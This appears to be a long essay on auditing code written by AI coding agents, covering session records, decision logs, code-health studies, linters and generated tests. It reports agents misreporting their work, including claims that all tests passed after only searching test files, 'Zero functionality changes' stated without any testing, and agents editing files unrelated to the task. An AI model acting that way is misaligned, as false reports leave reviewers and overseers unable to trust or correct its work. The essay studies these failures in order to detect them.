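With either Entire or Git AI, an auditor may be unable to find the agent session behind a commit. When GitLab squashes several commits into one, it drops Entire's ID by default. Git AI copies its notes to the squashed commit, but the transcript may be on one developer's laptop. Entire also lets a developer's push succeed when the session data fails to upload, so a missing session does not show that a person wrote the code.

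Putting the record in the commit message avoids some of these problems. spinellis.gr's *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes headers for the tool, the model, and each prompt and response. That works for a session with two prompts but would be unwieldy for one with 200. Summaries are shorter but less trustworthy. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) found that, in one scientific software project, raw session logs accumulated quickly and AI-written summaries of them shortened or obscured the agent's decisions.

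### A retry limit raised from 3 to 5

Suppose the online shop sends card payments to an outside provider. If a request fails, the program waits two seconds and tries again, up to a fixed number of retries. An agent opens a pull request with this diff:

```
- MAX_RETRIES = 3
+ MAX_RETRIES = 5
```

If each request fails at once, the last attempt now comes 10 seconds after the first, where before it came after 6. The diff gives the reviewer nothing else to go on. The provider may have become unreliable, a test may have been failing now and then, or the agent may have copied the number from another project. The decision log contains this entry:

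> Context: the payment provider restarts its servers every night and refuses requests for about 8 seconds. Decision: raise the retry limit from 3 to 5. Rejected: a longer wait between attempts, which would delay every customer whose first request fails. Consequence: a payment that cannot succeed takes 10 seconds to fail, up from 6.

The reviewer can now do the arithmetic. Three retries would run out during the restart, four would end just as it finishes, and five would leave two seconds to spare. Five retries makes sense if the facts are right, and an auditor can check those facts.

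| Claim | How to check it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts last about 8 seconds | Read the shop's error log for several nights | No failures at that hour, or failures lasting a minute |
| Five retries solve the problem and three do not | Simulate an 8-second outage with each limit | The result is the same with both limits |
| This is why the limit changed | Read the session transcript in order | The agent changed the number before it knew about the restarts |

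The simulation is worth running even when the reason is sound. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the results. The edit made no difference to the user because the page always requested 100 results, regardless of the default.

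The transcript can also show that the agent justified a change only after making it. Suppose a payment test failed, the agent raised the retry limit to 5, the test passed, and the agent then looked for a justification and found the nightly restarts. The restarts may be real, and the higher limit may help with them. But something else made the test fail, perhaps a bug that drops connections, and the extra retries now hide it.

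The order of events is probably the best evidence an auditor will get about the reason for a change, but it is not conclusive. A transcript shows what the model read and did, and a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. If a person asked for the change, the auditor can ask that person why.

### How often agents' accounts are wrong

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the description with the code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They gave each description a single score based on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. They set the cut-off using 600 pull requests they had labelled by hand. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were highly inconsistent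 with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

They also sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by hand. Of these, 45.4% described changes that the pull request did not contain, and 22.0% left out significant changes. Projects merged 115 of the highly inconsistent pull requests (28.3%), compared with 80.0% of the others. The lower rate may be because reviewers noticed the mismatch or because many of these pull requests were unfinished.

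The 1.7% is a rough figure because the score detected only 55% of the inconsistent descriptions in the hand-labelled set, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were false alarms. The score also cannot show whether the reason given for a change is true. For example, "Raise the retry limit so that payments survive the nightly restart" would score the same whether or not the provider ever restarts its servers.

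People's descriptions are not obviously better than agents'. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared agents' pull requests from the same collection with 6,618 by people. On a scale of textual similarity, agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's (0.72 against 0.68), while people's pull request descriptions matched their commits slightly better (0.88 against 0.86). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with their diffs.

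A stricter test, which checked each claim separately and counted unsupported claims as well as false ones, found a far higher error rate. Yang and colleagues used *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of sessions that developers had recorded with Entire, and compared 435 of the agents' reports to users with the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). Such reports tend to include more about testing and results than pull request descriptions do. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

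Comparing the report with the plan is a poor way to catch such errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions from the same collection. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan rather than the work. The measure is coarse because it compares sequences of broad action types, such as reading and writing, but it suggests that the plan and report will often agree even when the agent did something else. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched through the test files. In an example from *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

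An agent's reasons may be less reliable than its factual reports. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, examined a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude. Claude's statements to the user were accurate 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, 89.3% when it diagnosed a cause and 79.4% when it proposed a design fix. A decision log consists largely of diagnoses and design choices. The study covered only one project, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

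This makes the session record more valuable than the log, because the program that runs the agent records each command, not the agent itself. If the transcript was kept, a second AI can do much of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the transcript. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model with a one-line request found 60%.

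### Reviewing the specification instead of the diff

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that human audits of the specification replace code review as the main quality gate. An error in the specification returns every time an agent regenerates the code, and the next model may rewrite any line a reviewer has checked. The paper cites OpenAI's repository as an example of code that a team could regenerate from its documents, though Lopopolo describes no attempt to do so.

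The proposal depends on people reading specifications, and many don't. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read only parts of them or had another agent read them. In the 266 repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on them, though some discussion surely happened elsewhere. Length is also a problem. The plans Abubakar and colleagues collected averaged 876 words, and the longest had 5,227. That is too much to read for a one-character change. Practitioners mostly skip specifications for small changes and urgent fixes, so the new retry limit would probably never have had one.

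The code also has to match the specification. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that requires login sessions to expire after 30 minutes and code that expires them after 60. The agent may have made a mistake, or the team may later have chosen 60 and forgotten to update the document. An automatic comparison can find the mismatch but cannot determine which number is wrong. It finds nothing when one agent has carried the same misunderstanding into the specification, the code and the tests.

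A specification can also leave out the case that fails. Suppose the shop's specification requires payments to survive an 8-second outage, and the new retry limit meets that requirement. Sometimes the provider takes the money but its reply gets lost, so the program tries again and charges the customer twice. With more retries, the same customer can be charged more times. A person reading only the specification would have no reason to think of this, but someone reading the payment code might notice that the requests carry no ID to help the provider recognise a repeat.

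In the formula for escaped errors, a team that reads only specifications reduces r, the share of changes people read, to zero in the hope of lowering p, the share that contain an error. Before the team in the invented example reshaped its repository, readers caught 45% of the errors that got past the automatic checks. Afterwards they caught 15%. To leave users no worse off, specification review would have to prevent 45% of errors if the team adopted it before the reshaping, but only 15% if it did so afterwards. The proposal is therefore much less risky for a team that has already stopped reading most of its diffs.

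Agarwal and colleagues suggest a narrower version, in which people concentrate on acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished software must meet. Most participants who set or checked these criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem, although the study cannot show that these checks prevented any defects. For the shop, one criterion would be that a customer pays only once, however many times the program retries. An agent could turn that into a test in minutes, but somebody has to think of it first, and people often think of such cases while reading the code.

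## Code structure: what suits human readers and what suits models

Someone reading the shop's payment code will notice a missing ID only if the code is clear enough to follow. Rearranging code for agents may make it easier or harder for people to follow. Many developers expect it to become easier because they think messy code confuses everyone. Houston (2025) argues in *Stop Writing Code for Humans*, despite the title, that a project an agent can navigate is also easier for people, especially newcomers.

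Researchers at CodeScene and SonarSource have tested part of this claim. Both companies sell software that rates how hard code is for people to work on, and the researchers checked whether those ratings also predict how well models do.

### How CodeHealth scores a file

CodeScene's CodeHealth rating runs from 1 to 10, and a higher score means that a file should be easier for a person to understand. CodeScene's program searches the file for code smells, which are patterns that tend to make code hard to follow, and combines their number and severity into the score. For Python it looks for 25 smells, such as functions with many separate paths, conditions nested several levels deep, or too many inputs. Files that score 9 or above count as healthy. The scoring method is proprietary, but a given version always gives the same file the same score.

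*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence that the CodeHealth score reflects how difficult code is for humans. CodeHealth matched experts' maintainability ratings of a set of files better than competing metrics or the average expert did. In 39 commercial codebases, files with low scores took longer to work on and contained more defects. Borg and Tornhill both work for CodeScene. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* that every validation study they cite has at least one author who works there.

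CodeHealth measures only part of what makes code easy to audit. A file can score 10 and still contain a bug, such as starting the discount at the wrong amount. Renaming variables also rarely changes the score, although Borg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which developers found defects faster when variables had appropriate names.

### Refactoring 5,000 Python files

Borg and colleagues asked models to refactor code, which means restructuring it without changing what it does. They used 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems, each 60 to 120 lines long, half of them healthy and half unhealthy. Contest problems come with tests, so the researchers reran these after each refactoring and counted it as broken if any test failed. Five medium-sized models that anyone can download refactored all 5,000 files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agent Claude Code, which ran on the same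 model, each refactored a random 1,000 because that model costs more to run.

| | Broken, healthy code | Broken, unhealthy code | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 53.5% | 62.8% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | 44.3% | 59.4% | Yes |
| GLM-4 | 39.9% | 50.0% | Yes |
| gpt-oss | 35.9% | 47.0% | Yes |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.3% | 27.8% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | No |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | No |

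Qwen3-Coder, the most reliable of the five medium-sized models, broke 19.3% of healthy files and 27.8% of unhealthy ones, so it was 31% less likely to break a healthy file. At those rates, a team that refactored 1,000 files with it would break about 193 if all of them were healthy and 278 if none were. Avoiding 85 breakages is worthwhile, but the team would still need its tests to find the other 193.

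CodeHealth is also a weak predictor of which files will break. Borg and colleagues trained simple decision trees to predict breakages from CodeHealth and two other measures. CodeHealth was the most useful of the three, but the trees scored only about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, the differences between healthy and unhealthy files were small enough to be chance, but that does not prove that strong models handle messy code equally well. Claude Code broke 19 of 499 healthy files and 26 of 501 unhealthy ones, a relative reduction of 27%, which is close to Qwen3-Coder's. With so few failures, the true figure could be anything from a 59% reduction to a 31% increase. Reliably detecting a gap this small would take about 3,500 files of each kind, by a standard power calculation. The sample also had too few files scoring below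 7 to show how the models handle very bad code.

Claude Code's break rate was low partly because its changes were cautious. More than 60% of its successful refactorings left the CodeHealth score unchanged, often because the agent had only renamed variables and tidied the layout. Sonnet 4.5 without the agent improved the score and passed the tests on 69% of the unhealthy files, compared with 25% for Claude Code.

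In the formula for escaped errors, these break rates are evidence about how often changes contain an error (p) but not about how often a reader catches one (d), because nobody reviewed the refactored code. The tests caught every breakage in the table, so a project with equally good tests would have stopped them all before release. The experiment could not measure how often a model changed the program's behaviour in a way the tests missed.

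After finishing a batch of 400 files, Claude Code reported "Zero functionality changes" and said that all the algorithms worked identically. It could not have tested this, because the researchers had disabled its tool for running commands. Over the whole experiment it broke 45 files in 1,000, and a reviewer who believed such reports would have approved the broken files.

### Whether the same code confuses people and models

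The break rates do not explain why models have more trouble with unhealthy code. One possibility is that people and models find the same code surprising. Researchers measure a model's surprise with perplexity. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, based on the tokens before it. If the tokens that actually appear have probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N)

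A model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. The perplexity would be 1 if the model predicted every token correctly and with complete certainty.

Borg and colleagues found no useful link between perplexity and CodeHealth. The differences between healthy and unhealthy files were negligible for all five models they measured. Qwen3-Coder's median perplexity was 1.73 on healthy files and 1.77 on unhealthy ones, while Gemma 3's was slightly higher on healthy files, at 2.09 against 2.02.

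On much shorter pieces of code, *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) did find a link. The study used recordings of brain activity and eye movements that other researchers had made while 24 people read snippets of Java. In each of 72 pairs of snippets, one contained an "atom of confusion", a small pattern known to mislead programmers, and the other did the same thing more plainly. For example, `int R = 3 + V1++;` uses the value of V1 and then increases V1 by one in a single expression, while the plain version increases V1 on a separate line.

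The model, Qwen2.5-Coder, had higher perplexity on the confusing versions. Among those, readers tended to have a stronger brain response associated with confusion when the model's perplexity was higher (a correlation of 0.47). There was almost no correlation among the plain versions (0.05).

The two findings are compatible, because averaging over a file can hide one very confusing line. In an example from Abdelsalam and colleagues, making the key expression confusing raised the highest perplexity within it from 1 to 555, but raised the average for the whole snippet only from 20 to 26. Over 100 lines, the increase in the average would be even smaller.

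A team could therefore use a model to point reviewers to lines they might misread. Abdelsalam and colleagues searched for peaks in perplexity and found 64% of the known confusing patterns, but also flagged 27 of the 72 plain counterparts. They did not test whether the flags helped anybody find a bug. Earlier experiments had shown that atoms of confusion lead people to make more mistakes about what code does, so removing them would plausibly raise d.

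### What messy code costs an agent

An agent may have to work harder on messy code even when it succeeds. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues collected 465 pull requests that coding agents wrote for 246 open-source repositories. Four reviewing agents examined each for problems with security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth agent fixed what they found. The researchers repeated the process with three models.

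Among pull requests of the same size, each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% fewer tokens for Claude Sonnet 5, 4.8% fewer for Qwen3.6 and 6.1% fewer for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The median pull request scored 2.8 in the lowest band (below 4) and 9.7 in the healthy band. Because the reductions compound, Sonnet 5's token use at the higher score would be about 78% of its use at the lower one (0.965<sup>6.9</sup>). The agents took more steps and read more on the unhealthy code, but did not write more comments.

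File size may explain much of this. The median file had 2,146 lines in the lowest CodeHealth band and 128 in the healthy one. The agents could read at most 500 lines at a time, so they would need five requests to read the longer file in full and one to read the shorter. When the researchers controlled for file length, the association with CodeHealth became indistinguishable from zero for all three models. They argue that poor design increases token use by making files longer, since long functions and unrelated code in one file both lower the score and add lines. That is reasonable, but their data cannot separate the effect of bad design from that of length alone. Improving a file's score without shortening it may therefore not save tokens.

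Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, changed the code deliberately, which gives better evidence of cause. Both work for SonarSource and measured cleanliness with its product SonarQube. They used agents to make clean repositories messy or clean up messy ones, producing six pairs in which both versions behaved the same. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 attempts in all.

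The agent passed essentially the same share of hidden tests on the clean code (91.3%) as on the messy code (92.1%). On the clean code it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The token saving is small compared with the variation between identical attempts. Among ten such attempts, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. The agent also used more tokens on the clean version for 11 of the 27 tasks in parts of the code that differed between versions.

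As models improve, the main reason to keep code readable for agents may become that it saves them work. This is an inference from several studies with different tasks, none of which tested it. The medium-sized models broke unhealthy code more often than healthy code, whereas Sonnet 4.6 did equally well on clean and messy code, and the main difference was that messy code took it more work. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues did not test any company's flagship model, so the difference in work might also shrink with stronger models.

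A saving of 7% would be a weak incentive, and it wouldn't reliably help human readers, because it would reward anything that uses fewer tokens. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues warn that a quality metric tuned to agents' costs could gradually stop reflecting what people need, so they want metrics to stay tied to human maintainability.

### Removing layout, names and comments

Line breaks and indentation let a person see the structure of code at a glance, but a model has to process them as extra tokens. The shop's discount rule might look like this in Java, with amounts in pence:

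```java
// Orders of £100 or more get 10% off.
static int discountedTotal(int orderTotal) {
    if (orderTotal >= 10000) {
        return orderTotal - orderTotal / 10;
    }
    return orderTotal;
}
```

A token-saving version does exactly the same thing:

```java
static int d(int t){if(t>=10000){return t-t/10;}return t;}
```

The short version has lost its layout, its descriptive names and its comment. The evidence on each is different.

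In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to fill gaps in code, first with normal formatting and then without any optional spaces, indents or line breaks. Removing this formatting cut the input tokens for the code by 34.9% in Java but only 6.5% in Python, where indentation is part of the language. The average over four languages was about 24.5%. No model's success rate fell by more than 4.2 percentage points, and none of the falls was statistically significant. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old, and filling a gap is much simpler than working through a repository.

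The models also kept writing formatted code, so output tokens fell by only about 2.5%. When asked for unformatted output, GPT-4o managed it, but Gemini 1.5 removed spaces that the language requires, and its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%.

Pan and colleagues measured models, not human readers. However, missing indentation is one of the atoms of confusion in the brain-recording study, which is some evidence that removing it hurts people. Because Git compares files line by line, putting a function on one line also makes its change history less useful to reviewers. If an agent changes "greater than or equal to" to "greater than" in the readable function, the diff marks one short line. In the compact function, the diff marks the whole function, so the reviewer has to find the changed symbol unless the viewer highlights it. Git's blame command will then attribute the whole function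 to that commit, even though most of it is older.

People don't have to see the unformatted code. Pan and colleagues built a tool that strips the layout before the model reads the code and restores a standard layout afterwards, in 76 milliseconds on average. They checked that the conversion preserved the structure of every program in their test set. Such a tool could let a team save tokens while making review little or no harder. But it works only because layout follows fixed rules. A program could not restore shortened names in the same way, because it could not work out from `d` that a function was once called `discountedTotal`.

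Shortening names may not even save tokens overall. Ustynov (2026), in *Beyond Human-Readable*, tested a similar kind of compression on a log of 200 events from a simulated online shop. The readable log described events in plain words, such as a payment failing for lack of funds, while the compressed log used codes such as "PS" and "pf" and was 17% shorter in tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered the same five questions about each log, but the session with the compressed log used 67% more tokens. Ustynov attributes the increase to decoding the abbreviations. The experiment used logs rather than code and ran only one session per format, and identical sessions can vary a great deal. If the result holds for code, descriptive names suit both people and models.

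Comments are a harder case. In one of Trivedi and Schmitt's pairs, the clean version had about 8,200 more lines of comments, and Claude Code used 1.2% more input tokens on it than on the messy version. After the researchers removed redundant comments, such as those that repeated the next line of code, it used 18.0% fewer, partly because the files were shorter. A team trying to cut its bill might also delete the comment that says where the discount starts. A later reviewer who found "greater than" in the code would then have nothing to compare it with.

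### Repeated code and code written in-house

Programmers usually try to keep each rule in one place, so that nobody can update one copy and forget another. Ustynov argues that this matters less when an agent can reliably find and change every copy, though large-scale repetition would still do harm. Houston recommends some repetition in configuration files. Each package (a separately organised unit of code) would have its own complete file instead of inheriting settings from a chain of shared files. Neither an agent nor a person would have to trace the chain, but anyone changing a common setting would have to change it in every file.

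The one relevant measurement comes from Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, who predicted that agents would use more tokens fixing pull requests with duplicated code, since a fix might have to cover several places. They found no significant relationship in any of the three models, although complicated functions and conditions were associated with higher token use. Duplication may therefore add little to the tokens agents use. But the researchers did not check the quality of the fixes, and an agent would also use fewer tokens if it overlooked a copy.

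A reviewer can easily miss a forgotten copy because it does not appear in the diff. Suppose the shop has copied its discount rule into the checkout page, the invoice and the confirmation email, and an agent corrects only the first two. The reviewer sees two correct edits, and has to search the rest of the code or already know about the third copy to catch the mistake. Like the missing check behind Heartbleed, this error is hard to see because the reviewer has no wrong line to notice. This argument is based on how diffs work, and the cost study does not test it.

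A similar choice arises when an agent writes a small replacement for an outside library. Both the agent and the reviewer can then read the code in the repository instead of guessing how the library behaves. But the reviewer has more code to check, and the team loses the bug reports and fixes from the library's other users, though Heartbleed showed that those users can miss serious bugs. The in-house version may well be easier to audit if it is a ten-line function, but almost certainly not if it handles encryption, because few reviewers would know what to look for.

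### Flatter layouts and larger files

Houston spent six weeks developing a coding agent called mycoder and watched it get lost in deeply nested folders. In one example, the code for a password box is in its own file, six folders down. Houston would put it in the file for the login form, two folders down. In another example, Houston merges 17 or more small packages into three. Houston estimates that mycoder might need five minutes to map how the original packages depend on one another, and says that new team members struggle with them too. Houston bases the timing on personal experience and asserts the benefit to people without supporting it.

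Ustynov makes a similar case with rough arithmetic. An agent needs one request and 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to read an 800-line file, but 15 requests and more than 20,000 tokens if the same logic is spread over 15 files. This comparison assumes the agent needs all of the code. Ustynov also notes that models can overlook information in the middle of a long text, and describes the recommendations about code structure as hypotheses that still need to be tested experimentally.

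The measurements so far give little support for using larger files. Larger files were associated with higher costs in the study by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues. In Trivedi and Schmitt's study, clean code saved 10.7% of input tokens on tasks that spanned several modules, but none on tasks centred on one dense piece of code, because the clean-up had spread the logic over more places.

Two cases from the experiment suggest why. In commons-bcel, a Java library, the clean-up replaced two functions of several hundred lines each with short ones that each called about ten named helpers. One task then used 35% fewer input tokens because the agent could search for the helper it needed. In a program called genie, the clean-up added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged, and one task used 8% more input tokens. Whether a search leads straight to the right code seems to matter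 more than the number of files. This probably also helps a person tracing a fault, though the experiment did not include any people.

Developers' experience conflicts. OpenAI's team, which accepts code that does not match human taste, has Codex working in about 500 packages, the opposite of what Houston advises. For human readers, the best evidence is that low CodeHealth scores are linked to slower work and more defects. Very long functions and files with unrelated contents lower the score, so this evidence counts against merging files merely to save an agent some requests. It doesn't apply to flatter folders, because CodeHealth does not measure folder structure.

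### Languages designed for agents

Some developers want to go further and design programming languages for agents. Ustynov describes several proposals. Haupt argues for common English words instead of abbreviations, because models can often process a whole word with less computation. Ronacher thinks languages that mark structure with indentation, as Python does, are a problem for models. Other languages, such as Quasar and Pel, are for agents to express or coordinate their own actions, so they would not necessarily change the application code that an auditor reads.

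Measurements on existing languages suggest that a new one would start at a disadvantage. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) had five models attempt 100 programming problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. After adjusting for problem difficulty, the models used between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many output tokens in OCaml as in Python. Success rates were similar, except that Gemma did much worse in OCaml.

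Most of the extra tokens went to reasoning and revision. Qwen typically reached a correct solution on its first attempt in Python, after 1,756 tokens, but needed six turns and 3,330 tokens in OCaml. Agents kept writing OCaml programs that would not compile, and some worked out a solution in Python first. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on far less OCaml than Python. If so, a new language would require even more tokens until models were trained on it, however compact its programs were. Pan and colleagues mention a simplified version of Python for AI that has this drawback, since a model needs further training to use it.

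The effect on human auditors is so far a matter of argument. A language with plain words and few hidden rules might be easier to review than many existing ones, but new reviewers would have to learn it, and the team would find fewer outsiders able to check its code. Anyone who could not read it would depend on a translation. Ustynov suggests designing such a language with two forms from the start, one for machines and one for people. If a fixed program converted between them, the team could test that the conversion was exact, but if a model wrote the human version, the auditor would again be checking a summary.

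## Linters, types and tests that check code without a reader

A program can do part of the audit by applying the same rule to every change, including changes that nobody reads. Lopopolo reports that OpenAI's team first turns review comments and users' bug reports into documentation, and "when documentation falls short, we promote the rule into code".

Linters, types and tests raise c, the share of errors caught automatically, in the formula for escaped errors. They might also raise d, the chance that a reader catches an error, by leaving the reader less to look for. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of agents' pull requests on GitHub, found that much of the revision work came from a mismatch with the project's conventions rather than from functional errors. A linter can check many such conventions. None of the studies below measured whether reviewers then spend the time they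 save on functional errors.

### One forbidden import

Suppose a reviewer at the online shop keeps commenting that the discount rules must not use code from the web pages, because a nightly invoice program also calculates discounts and runs without any web pages. An automated check can't enforce this until somebody says which files count as discount rules and which as web pages. The shop therefore sorts its folders into the six layers that OpenAI uses, in this order: types, config, repo (here, the code that reads the database), service (the business rules), runtime (the code that starts the program) and UI (the web pages). Each layer may import, or use code from, only the layers before it.

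An agent now has to show the discounted price in a confirmation email. It finds a function in the UI folder that turns 9000 pence into "£90.00", and imports it into the discount file. The code works and the tests pass. The linter reads the import statement, looks up the layer of each file and compares their positions. Service comes fourth and UI sixth, so the linter reports an error and the merge gate blocks the pull request:

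```
service/Discount.java, line 3: service code must not import from ui.
Found: ui.Prices.formatPrice
Why: the nightly invoice program runs without the web pages.
Fix: return the amount in pence and let the caller format it.
```

Following the last line, the agent removes the import, returns the amount in pence and runs the linter again. The reviewer gets a diff without the bad import and doesn't need to know the rule exists.

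Forbidden imports can also make code harder to test. *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation* (2025) gives the example of business logic that developers can't test on its own because it imports a particular database library.

If each of the six layers could import from the other five, there would be 6 × 5 = 30 possible dependencies. A strict order allows only one direction between each pair of layers, so the linter rejects half of these dependencies. This helps an auditor most when tracing what a change might break. A change to types can still affect all five other layers, but a change to service can affect only runtime and UI, and a change to UI affects no other layer. Averaged across the six layers, a change can affect 2.5 others, compared with 5 without the rule.

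The linter checks only imports, though, so it misses cases where one layer affects another through the database, such as when a web page writes a wrong value that the code that calculates discounts then reads. Enforcing the order of the layers also doesn't ensure that the discount starts at the right amount.

### How much enforcement adds to a written rule

People and agents seldom break dependency rules once someone has written them down. Ghimire and Damian followed 7,480 commits to code covered by such a rule and confirmed 14 new violations, about one in 534 commits. A reviewer checking imports by eye would have to check hundreds of commits to catch one mistake, which is a good reason to automate the check.

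Ghimire and Damian's checker also makes mistakes. Only 14 of the 30 commits it flagged had broken a rule, and it missed violations of 5 of 40 rules that it reported as intact. Older code may also break a new rule. When one project banned a standard Go library from its business code, 107 imports already violated the ban, and there were still 107 at the end of the study. A merge gate there would have to accept those 107 imports as known exceptions and reject any new ones.

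Sharma (2026) tested enforcement directly in *ContextCov*, a system that uses AI models to turn the rules in a context file into checks. It generated 788 checks for 12 Python projects, and an agent then attempted 300 tasks in each condition. The share of final patches that broke no rule was 67.0% with the context file alone, 50.3% with comments from an AI critic, and 88.3% with error messages from the checks. This comparison is biased toward the checks, because the same checks were used to identify violations. But the agent also solved more tasks with the checks than with the file alone (57.3% against 53.0%), as measured by the benchmark's own tests.

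People inspected 384 of the violations that ContextCov reported in existing code and found that 82.8% were genuine. Some rules can't be checked by looking at what code imports. For example, the context file for Microsoft's editor VS Code forbids a component from using another component's storage keys to change it, and a list of imports doesn't show whether code does that. ContextCov gives such rules to an AI model and issues a warning instead of blocking the change.

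### The checks at Red Hat and KubeStellar

*Engineering an AI-ready code base* (Riccardo Forina, Red Hat, 2026) describes a team that wrote its rules for people and then found that they suited agents. The team was replacing the access management pages of Red Hat's Hybrid Cloud Console, and the old and new versions were in the same repository. The rules about what the two versions could share were in chat threads and review comments. Some were hard to remember. For example, new features that handled roles, groups or workspaces had to use the new permission system, while other new features could use the old one.

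The team spent a day writing its rules in an AGENTS.md file of about 200 lines. The team also turned the most important rules into four lint rules, with the exceptions built in, using a few hundred lines of code. Another 23 documents explain the reasons for the rules and the patterns to follow. Forina points out that a reviewer catches a violation only if they know the rule and remember to check for it.

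Before this, the team's AI assistant had imported code across the boundary between the two versions and used the wrong permission checks. Forina reports that afterwards its code was usually right the first time and the linter caught the rest, but does not count the violations before or after. The figures given are for output, with commits rising from about 12 a month to 53 in January 2026. One of them touched 840 files. Forina reviewed everything, in more depth where the risk was higher. A linter can rule out a forbidden import in all 840 files, which a tired reader can't, but checking the rest of that commit depended on the tests and on how closely Forina read it.

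KubeStellar Console is a dashboard for managing clusters of servers, and Andy Anderson was its only maintainer. In an account for the CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, Anderson says that coding agents worked well for two weeks, then broke builds and edited files unrelated to the task. Anderson was soon spending more time undoing changes than reviewing them. Four months on, the project had 63 automated workflows and 32 nightly test suites, which covered areas such as speed, accessibility and missing values, and its tests ran 91% of the code.

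*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026), a longer paper, reports that the project later had 74 workflows, including a gate on every pull request that required 80% coverage. In 100 days the project merged 4,499 pull requests and closed 713 unmerged, an acceptance rate of 86.3%. That is 45 merges a day, so one person reading them all in an eight-hour day would have had less than 11 minutes for each. The acceptance rate measures the share of pull requests that were merged, which may differ from the share that were correct.

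One drag-and-drop test nearly undid the arrangement because it passed only about 85% of the time, depending on the timing of an animation. A gate with one such test blocks about 15% of sound changes. With ten independent ones, a sound change would pass them all only about 20% of the time (0.85<sup>10</sup>). People and agents then learn to rerun the tests until they pass, and a change with a real fault can get through the same way. Anderson spent three days repairing that test, whereas OpenAI's team often handles intermittent failures by running the tests again later.

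### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

Coverage of 91% means that the tests run 91% of the code. A test can detect a mistake only if someone has written the correct expected result into it, and the agent that wrote the code may not know that result.

Suppose an agent writes the shop's discount with "greater than", so an order of exactly £100 wrongly gets no discount. When the agent then writes tests, it reads its own code and records £100 as the expected price of that order, so the test passes. If somebody later corrects the comparison, the test fails and the correction looks like a mistake. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) cites evidence that models shown faulty code tend to follow what the code does rather than what the task requires.

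Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often LLM-generated tests protect faults instead of exposing them. They planted small faults in 145 past pull requests to three scientific and data-analysis projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of these tests protected the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and exposed it. The rest passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy case, the planted fault made a function raise an error when called with its default settings, and the new test passed only if the function raised that error.

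The usual way of generating tests makes this worse because the generator treats a test that fails on the current code as broken, and rewrites or discards it. Charoosaei and colleagues kept such tests to count them, but an ordinary tool would have discarded every test that exposed a fault. Between 83% and 91% of the protective tests still protected against their fault at the end of the project history studied. The experiment used a small model that worked from the code without a separate statement of what the change should do, so an agent with a good task description would probably do better.

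A team can avoid the problem by having somebody write the expected results from the requirement, without looking at the code. Ma and Nasir U. (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had five models do this for ten real bugs, and the results followed the requirement more closely than the code. With only ten bugs, this is a pilot study, but the approach would suit an auditor because the shop's owner can check that £99.99 stays £99.99 and £100 becomes £90 without reading any Java.

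### The mutation score

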